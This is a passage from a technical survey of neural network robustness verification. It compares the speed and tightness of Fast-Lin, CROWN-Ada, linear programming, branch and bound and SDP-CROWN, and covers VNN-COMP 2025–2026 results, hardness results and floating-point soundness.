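Weng and colleagues write that their algorithms are more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Fast-Lin exceeds that factor in every row, with a minimum of about 11,700 on the two-layer network and a maximum of nearly seven million on the three-layer one. However, only Reluplex returns the exact distance, so Fast-Lin's six-millisecond running time doesn't help a user who needs that distance. Fast-Lin may be enough for a user who only wants to know whether a radius of 0.01 is safe.

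### Where "33–14,000 times faster" comes from

The comparison with linear programming is fairer than the one with Reluplex, since both methods return a certified radius. However, the published speedup range of 33 to 14,000 times combines results from two baselines and two network sizes.

In each row of their tables, Weng and colleagues calculate the speedup by comparing whichever of their two algorithms certified the larger radius with whichever linear-programming (LP) method did. On the 20-neuron networks, that LP method is usually LP-Full, and every speedup above 3,305 is on these networks. The largest, 14,742, is for l-1 changes on the 3 × [20] network, where LP-Full took 82 seconds and Fast-Lin took 5.56 milliseconds. The faster LP baseline took 1.47 seconds on the same problem, about 264 times as long as Fast-Lin, and certified a radius of 3.10, compared with 3.57 for LP-Full.

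The speedup factor can depend as much on the choice of algorithm as on the choice of baseline. For the least likely target on that network, Fast-Lip's l-1 radius was 1% larger than Fast-Lin's, so the speedup is calculated from Fast-Lip's time. Fast-Lip took 66 milliseconds, compared with 6 for Fast-Lin, which lowers the factor to 1,304.

LP-Full may also have been slower than necessary. The 2 × [20] network has one hidden layer, so LP-Full and LP solve the same linear program there, but LP-Full took 1.93 seconds and LP took 0.23. LP-Full was probably also solving linear programs for the first-layer neurons, which would inflate its times on the deeper network too.

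On layers of 1,024 neurons, LP was the only feasible baseline. These are the average times in seconds for random targets, with the speedups Weng and colleagues report.

| Network and norm | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | LP | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [1024], l-infinity | 0.156 | 0.219 | 20.8 | 133 |
| 2 × [1024], l-2 | 0.128 | 0.234 | 195 | 1,523 |
| 2 × [1024], l-1 | 0.139 | 1.40 | 48.1 | 34 |
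| 3 × [1024], l-infinity | 1.12 | 1.11 | 52.7 | 47 |
| 3 × [1024], l-2 | 0.906 | 0.914 | 714 | 788 |
| 3 × [1024], l-1 | 0.863 | 3.84 | 109 | 126 |

Across all three kinds of target, the speedup ranges from 33 to 3,305 times. It is largest for the l-2 norm, whose quadratic constraint slows Gurobi down but does not change how much computation Fast-Lin does. It is smallest for l-1 changes on the two-layer network, where Fast-Lip gave the larger radius but took ten times as long as Fast-Lin.

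The l-infinity rows are probably the most useful for choosing between the methods. Fast-Lin was 133 times faster than LP with two layers and 47 times faster with three, but its radius was about 9% smaller. Its advantage shrank because the second hidden layer requires the first full matrix product. Adding that layer multiplied Fast-Lin's time by seven and LP's by only 2.5. The gap would not necessarily have narrowed further with four layers, since LP became too slow to run.

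Testing against every class at once widens the speed gap again. Fast-Lin has done nearly all its computation by the time it reaches the output, so extra targets add almost no time, whereas LP needs a separate linear program for each. On the 3 × [1024] network, Fast-Lin took 0.92 seconds for all targets and LP took 227 seconds, or 248 times as long.

Fast-Lip scales less well than Fast-Lin. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, it took about three times as long for l-infinity changes, up to 119 seconds, and certified radii 6 to 17 times smaller.

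### What CROWN-Ada costs

CROWN-Ada should take about twice as long as Fast-Lin because it runs two backward recursions instead of one. Zhang and colleagues report an increase of less than a factor of two, but in their table the factor exceeds two in five of the nine rows for the 4 × [1024] network. For l-infinity changes and random targets on that network, CROWN-Ada took 3.57 seconds and Fast-Lin took 1.53, a factor of 2.3.

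On the other networks with three or more layers, it lies between 1.6 and 2.0. With only one hidden layer, there are no large matrix products to repeat, and CROWN-Ada was slightly faster than Fast-Lin.

Running times from the two papers aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used a newer processor. Fast-Lin took 2.25 seconds on the 4 × [1024] network in the first paper and 1.53 in the second. CROWN-Ada took 3.57 seconds in the second paper, about 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin. Dividing by the older Fast-Lin time would give only 1.6.

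CROWN-Ada was far faster than linear programming (LP). On the 3 × [1024] network with l-infinity changes, CROWN-Ada took 1.37 seconds, while LP took 52.7 seconds on an older processor. CROWN-Ada also certified a larger radius on this network.

### How a loose bound became part of exact verifiers

In 2018, users had to choose between a fast lower bound and a slow exact answer. Current exact verifiers compute the fast bound thousands of times while searching for the exact answer.

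Branch and bound, the search that Xu and colleagues ran with α-CROWN, connects them. It splits undecided neurons into on and off cases and drops every case whose lower bound on the margin is positive. A split neuron is linear in each case and needs no relaxation, so the bounds usually improve.

Network A needs only one split. Its margin is g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 1, with z1 = x1 + x2 + 1 and z2 = x1 − x2. The exact distance is 1. Take ε between 0.5 and 1, keep CROWN-Ada's lower line z1 for the first neuron, and split the second:

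- second neuron off: g ≥ z1 + 1 = x1 + x2 + 2
- second neuron on: g ≥ z1 − z2 + 1 = 2·x2 + 2

Both lower bounds have a minimum of 2 − 2ε over the ball, which is positive for every ε below 1. Two fast passes therefore certify every radius up to the exact distance, which the linear program over the whole ball could not do.

On a large network, the running time depends on the number of cases and the time each one takes. Linear programming's tighter bounds reduce the number of cases because the verifier can drop them sooner, but linear bounds take less time per case. The bounds on hidden neurons from the first pass remain valid in every case, since each case covers only part of the ball, so a verifier can reuse them and repeat only the pass from the margin to the input. On the 3 × [1024] network, that pass needs about two million multiplications, which take milliseconds on one core, while each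 of LP's linear programs took more than three seconds.

Suppose a linear program takes a thousand times as long as a backward pass. Each level of splitting at most doubles the number of cases, so the linear program saves time overall only if it removes about ten levels. Whether it does depends on how loose the backward-pass bound is, which is why Xu and colleagues' verifier overtook linear programming only once they optimised the slopes.

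Graphics processors then widened the gap in running time. Backward substitution performs the same matrix operations for every case, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of cases at once. A simplex solver's steps depend on the values in each problem, which makes it much harder to run in large batches. auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, runs its bound propagation on graphics processors. Luna, the bound propagator from 2026, implements the same kind of computation in C++.

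Fast bounds also help the solvers they are compared with. Tjeng and colleagues had already used such bounds to reduce the number of binary variables in their mixed-integer programs. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN passes its optimised bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

ReluSplitter, a tool from George Mason University, makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network to have more undecided neurons without changing the function it computes.

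### The verification competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. In both years, a tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer. It earned no extra points for finishing before a problem's time limit, so the rankings measure how much a tool can solve in the time allowed.

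α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen and colleagues report. Its developers had added a step that discards parts of a case already known to be safe and tightens the hidden bounds in what remains. They write that this cut the total running time by more than half when verifying stability certificates for neural network controllers.

It won again in 2026, when the main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives these results for five of the 13 tools.

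| Tool | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, in second place, was new. Its two developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it combines slope optimisation in the style of α-CROWN with branch and bound on a graphics processor. PyRAT bounds networks with zonotopes and also splits inputs or neurons. NeuralSAT borrows its search from solvers for logical formulas, which learn from each failed case. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools in both years ran linear bound propagation inside branch and bound on graphics processors.

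SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, shows roughly how far the bounds go without branching. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if none of them settles the question. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Branching is probably the main reason for that difference, but not the only one, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and, by the organisers' count, took part in 17 sets of problems, against 24 for α,β-CROWN.

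The competition still uses the collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, each of the 186 problems from those networks had a time limit of 116 seconds, so that the whole set would fit into six hours. The hardware is not comparable, since a 2026 entrant could use a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

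Exact verification is still slow on the networks that researchers most want to certify. For a new set of problems, Kaulen trained six convolutional image classifiers with a recent certified-training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a 1,000-second limit per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%) unresolved. The unresolved share varied widely between networks, as these results for CIFAR-10 show.

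| Radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The standard-width network's 66.04% is well above 60.5%, the best deterministic result at this radius in 2022. The wide network looks worse, but α,β-CROWN reached its time limit on one image in seven without deciding it, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. The two networks therefore can't be compared. Kaulen calls complete verification a major bottleneck for progress in certified training.

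## Limits: hardness of approximation, one-neuron relaxations and rounding error

Even α,β-CROWN left some of Kaulen's test cases unresolved. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect that some cases will always be slow, but no estimate of how many.

### Approximating the distance is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues had shown that exact verification is NP-complete. Weng and colleagues asked whether an approximate answer is easier to get. If a method certifies a radius r, its approximation ratio is r0/r, which is 1 for an exact method and grows as the certificate weakens. They proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of

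(1 − o(1))·ln n

for l-1 changes to a ReLU network with n neurons. The term o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

The proof turns set cover into a verification problem. Set cover is the problem of finding the smallest number of sets in a given collection that together contain every element of a list. Earlier work had proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number within a factor of (1 − o(1))·ln n, where n is the number of elements. For a collection of d sets, Weng and colleagues build the following network.

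1. It has one input u per set, and all inputs start at 0. Raising an input towards 1 stands for choosing that set.
2. Two ReLUs turn each input into t = ReLU(u − 1 + 1/d) − ReLU(1/d − u). This is −1/d at u = 0, stays at 0 between 1/d and 1 − 1/d, and reaches 1/d at u = 1.
3. Each element has a maximum gate, which returns the largest t among the sets that contain the element.
4. A minimum gate at the output returns the smallest of these maxima.

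ReLUs can build both gates, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

At the starting point the output is −1/d, and the class changes when the output becomes positive. For that to happen, every element must belong to at least one set whose input is above 1 − 1/d. Those sets form a cover, so r0 is the size of the smallest cover times 1 − 1/d. For example, if d = 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3} must cover the elements 1, 2 and 3, the smallest cover is the first two sets, so r0 = 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. A fast algorithm that approximated r0 well on every such network would approximate the size of the smallest cover almost equally well.

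The argument needs the l-1 norm because that norm adds up the changes made for each chosen set. In the l-infinity norm, raising every input by some amount gives the same distance as raising one input by that amount, so r0 is 1 − 1/d for every collection, whatever the size of the cover. In the l-2 norm, the distance grows with the square root of the cover's size, so the same network would rule out only approximation ratios up to about √(ln n).

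The theorem shows that every fast method must fail on some networks, such as those that encode hard set-cover problems. There is no known reason why training on images would produce such a network, so the theorem does not explain the gaps between certified radii and attack distances on trained networks. The linear bounds can also fail when r0 is easy to find. On the one-input network whose margin never falls below 0.15, r0 is infinite, but CROWN-Ada certifies a radius of only 0.55.

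### Few inputs do not make the problem easy

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether verification gets easier when a network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a line in the plane. A thousand such lines cut the plane into at most 500,501 regions, and the output is linear in each, so a computer can check them all. With d inputs, ℓ layers of weights and n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). The open question was whether another algorithm could keep d out of the exponent.

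Under standard assumptions, the answer is no for any fixed number of layers, from two up. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, checking every region is essentially the best possible method. Deciding whether the output is positive anywhere is also NP-hard when the number of layers can grow, even for a network with a single input.

Suppose the output in that question is the target's score minus the predicted class's score. If it is never positive, no input receives the target label, so r0 against that target is infinite in every norm. A method with any guaranteed approximation ratio would have to distinguish an infinite r0 from a finite one, so the difficulty is not limited to l-1 changes. However, the argument allows inputs of any size, whereas pixel values have a fixed range.

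Froese and colleagues also extended Virmaux and Scaman's hardness result for exact Lipschitz constants from the l-2 norm to every l-p norm. But the l-1 constant can be computed in polynomial time for input-convex networks, which are designed so that the output is a convex function of the input.

### Why no pair of lines beats the triangle

The LP relaxation sets a separate limit that also applies to trained networks. The region between any valid pair of lines contains the LP's triangle, so with the same pre-activation bounds l and u, no choice of lines can give a tighter bound than the linear program.

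Tighter l and u do not change this conclusion. The triangle for a narrower interval lies inside the triangle for a wider one. Therefore no method of this kind, including α-CROWN, can give tighter bounds than LP-Full, which solves linear programs at every layer.

Salman and colleagues proved that dual methods have the same limit. The dual of the relaxed problem and the dual of the original problem, in which the ReLUs are exact, both have the same optimum as the relaxed problem. The result extends to sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, with the smallest convex region containing the curve in place of the triangle.

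To measure how much the limit matters, they computed the tightest version on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. They compared it with Wong and Kolter's bounds, which match Fast-Lin's, and with a mixed-integer solver limited to an hour per problem. The next table covers MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network already misclassifies or that some l-infinity change within the radius could make it misclassify. The last two columns give proven upper bounds on robust error.

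| Training | Radius | Robust error, from the mixed-integer solver | Limit from the best triangles | Limit from Wong and Kolter's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| against a certificate | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| against a certificate | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

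On the ordinary network, the best triangle relaxations closed 35 to 40% of the gap between the fast bound and the true error, but the resulting bound was still about twice the true error or more. In the bottom row, they closed 95% of the gap, but at that radius the network already fails on 60% of the images.

Salman and colleagues also compared the certified radius with the distance an attack needed, on ten images from each dataset. The attack needed 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times for CIFAR-10 networks. Part of that gap may exist because the attack can miss closer adversarial examples. Salman and colleagues add that the limit need not matter for training, because some of the most robust networks of the time had been trained with interval bounds, which are much looser.

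### Getting past the triangle

The limit applies only to methods that relax each activation function using its scalar input z alone. On network A, such methods can certify an l-infinity radius of at most 0.75, which the best lower slope already achieves. Branch and bound exceeds the limit by splitting neurons, and RecurJac does so by bounding slopes instead of values.

A method can also go further while still treating neurons one at a time, if it keeps track of what makes up z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The second neuron of network A outputs y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). The top side of its triangle is y2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + ε, but two stronger limits hold everywhere in the ball:

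y2 ≤ x1 + ε and y2 ≤ ε − x2.

The triangle's side is only the average of the two. The first neuron's output is at least x1 + x2 + 1, so the first of the stronger limits gives

g ≥ (x1 + x2 + 1) − (x1 + ε) + 1 = x2 + 2 − ε ≥ 2 − 2ε.

This is the exact minimum for ε between 0.5 and 1, and it certifies every radius up to r0. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such limits, but a fast routine finds the ones that matter. In the paper's experiments, an algorithm that propagates these limits without a general solver verified more than the best possible triangle method.

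### The l-2 ball and SDP-CROWN

Bound propagation also has a weakness in the l-2 norm. Each neuron's linear bounds hold over its whole interval, so the bounds for a layer of n neurons hold over a box. If the layer's inputs stay inside a ball, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so the bounds allow for points that cannot occur.

Semidefinite programs avoid this by modelling the neurons jointly, but they optimise over a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons. They become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, used the dual of such a program to derive a formula that needs no solver. Suppose z stays within an l-2 distance ρ of a point z0, and let c be the weights on the ReLUs. For any vector of slopes s and any λ > 0,

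c·ReLU(z) ≥ s·z − ½·(λ(ρ² − ‖z0‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ),

where the i-th entry of φ is the smallest of c_i − s_i − λ·z0_i, s_i + λ·z0_i and 0. The slopes can come from CROWN or α-CROWN, and λ is the only new parameter in each layer.

Network A suits the formula well. Its first weight matrix stretches every l-2 distance by √2, so z = (z1, z2) stays within √2·ε of (1, 0). Setting s = 0 and λ = 1 gives φ = (0, −1) and

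g ≥ 1 − ε².

This certifies every l-2 radius below 1, which is the exact distance, whereas the best lower slope certified 0.884. The bound can be checked by hand. When both neurons are on, ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) plus half the squared distance from (z1, z2) to (1, 0) equals ½·z1² + ½·(z2 − 1)², which is never negative. The other cases work the same way.

Chiu and colleagues proved that for a single layer of n ReLUs centred at zero, the constant in the new bound can be up to √n times tighter than the one from bound propagation. They then tested whole networks on 200 images each, measuring the share of images verified as robust to l-2 changes of a fixed size. An attack set the upper limit on that share.

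| Network | Attack limit | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | α-CROWN | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% | 36% | 1.5% | 29% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5% | 81.5% | 16% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 59.5% | 49.5% | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5% | 63.5% | 5% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

On the largest network, which has about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and β-CROWN took 289. On the small fully connected network, β-CROWN verified slightly more images than SDP-CROWN. A full semidefinite program verified 53% there, but took about 0.3 hours per image.

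The product of norms beats α-CROWN in every row, the reverse of most results in the 2018 papers. Chiu and colleagues retrained all of these networks to have a small Lipschitz bound, because otherwise few methods would certify anything useful at these radii. That training favours the norm product, so the gains of SDP-CROWN over α-CROWN may differ on ordinary networks.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates each neuron's range from random inputs and builds the CROWN lines on these estimates, which are narrower than worst-case ranges. Its certified radii were up to 3.62 times those of worst-case methods, but they hold only with a chosen confidence of at least 99%, because, as with CLEVER, a random sample can miss the rare inputs that an attacker would look for.

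### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The soundness proofs for Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CROWN assume exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, while the 64-bit format gives 1. Reordering the sum as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

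Rounding errors in the verifier, the network, or both can invalidate a certificate. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructed adversarial images for networks that a verifier had certified. It also made CROWN return wrong results, though only by altering the network's weights or architecture.

A search for the largest certified radius ends close to the point where the lower bound reaches zero, so a small rounding error there could change the answer. For ordinary weights, reducing the radius slightly should leave enough room. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up is more rigorous, because the computed range then always contains the exact one.

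Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation, but the result still describes a network that computes with real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit the difference between real and floating-point arithmetic. They gave an MNIST classifier a neuron that computes a sum like the one above and a backdoor that changes the predicted labels when the neuron returns the wrong value. One such network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic.

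The output of other versions depends on the order of addition, which varies with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. With the same library on the same graphics processor, one network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly. All eight missed the backdoor that reacts to precision. They all detected the easiest order-based backdoor but missed the hardest, although the hardest never activated in any environment tested. These results matter for anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted supplier, but because an attacker chose the weights, they do not show that rounding has invalidated a certificate for an ordinarily trained network.

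If the order of operations is fixed and known, bound propagation can use the same order and precision, and its bounds then hold for the deployed network. Finding bounds that hold for every order is much harder, and Szász and colleagues suspect that it is NP-hard. Networks that compute with integers avoid the problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding error for certificates that use Lipschitz constants. It cites a floating-point version of mixed-integer verification and a formally verified robustness certifier.

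### Certificates that others can check

Checking a CROWN certificate is easier than finding a good one. Given the lines, a checker only has to confirm that each is valid on its interval and repeat the matrix products. The check does not depend on how the lines were found.

*Certified but Private* uses this property in its zero-knowledge proofs. The network's owner publishes a commitment to the weights, which hides them and prevents the owner from changing them later. The owner then runs CROWN outside the proof and proves only that the results satisfy the necessary constraints. For sigmoid and tanh, the proof checks four points per line instead of searching for the point where the line touches the curve. The system handles networks with 2.9 million parameters, while an earlier system for proving fairness in zero knowledge handled about 100.

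These proofs use integers, so the order of additions cannot affect the result. However, the system multiplies each weight by a scaling factor and rounds the result, then rounds again whenever it changes the scale, so the integer network differs from the original. The bound carries over to the original network only if the rounding errors are small enough or always fall on the safe side. A user also needs evidence that the model answering queries has the committed weights, which requires a separate proof for each prediction.
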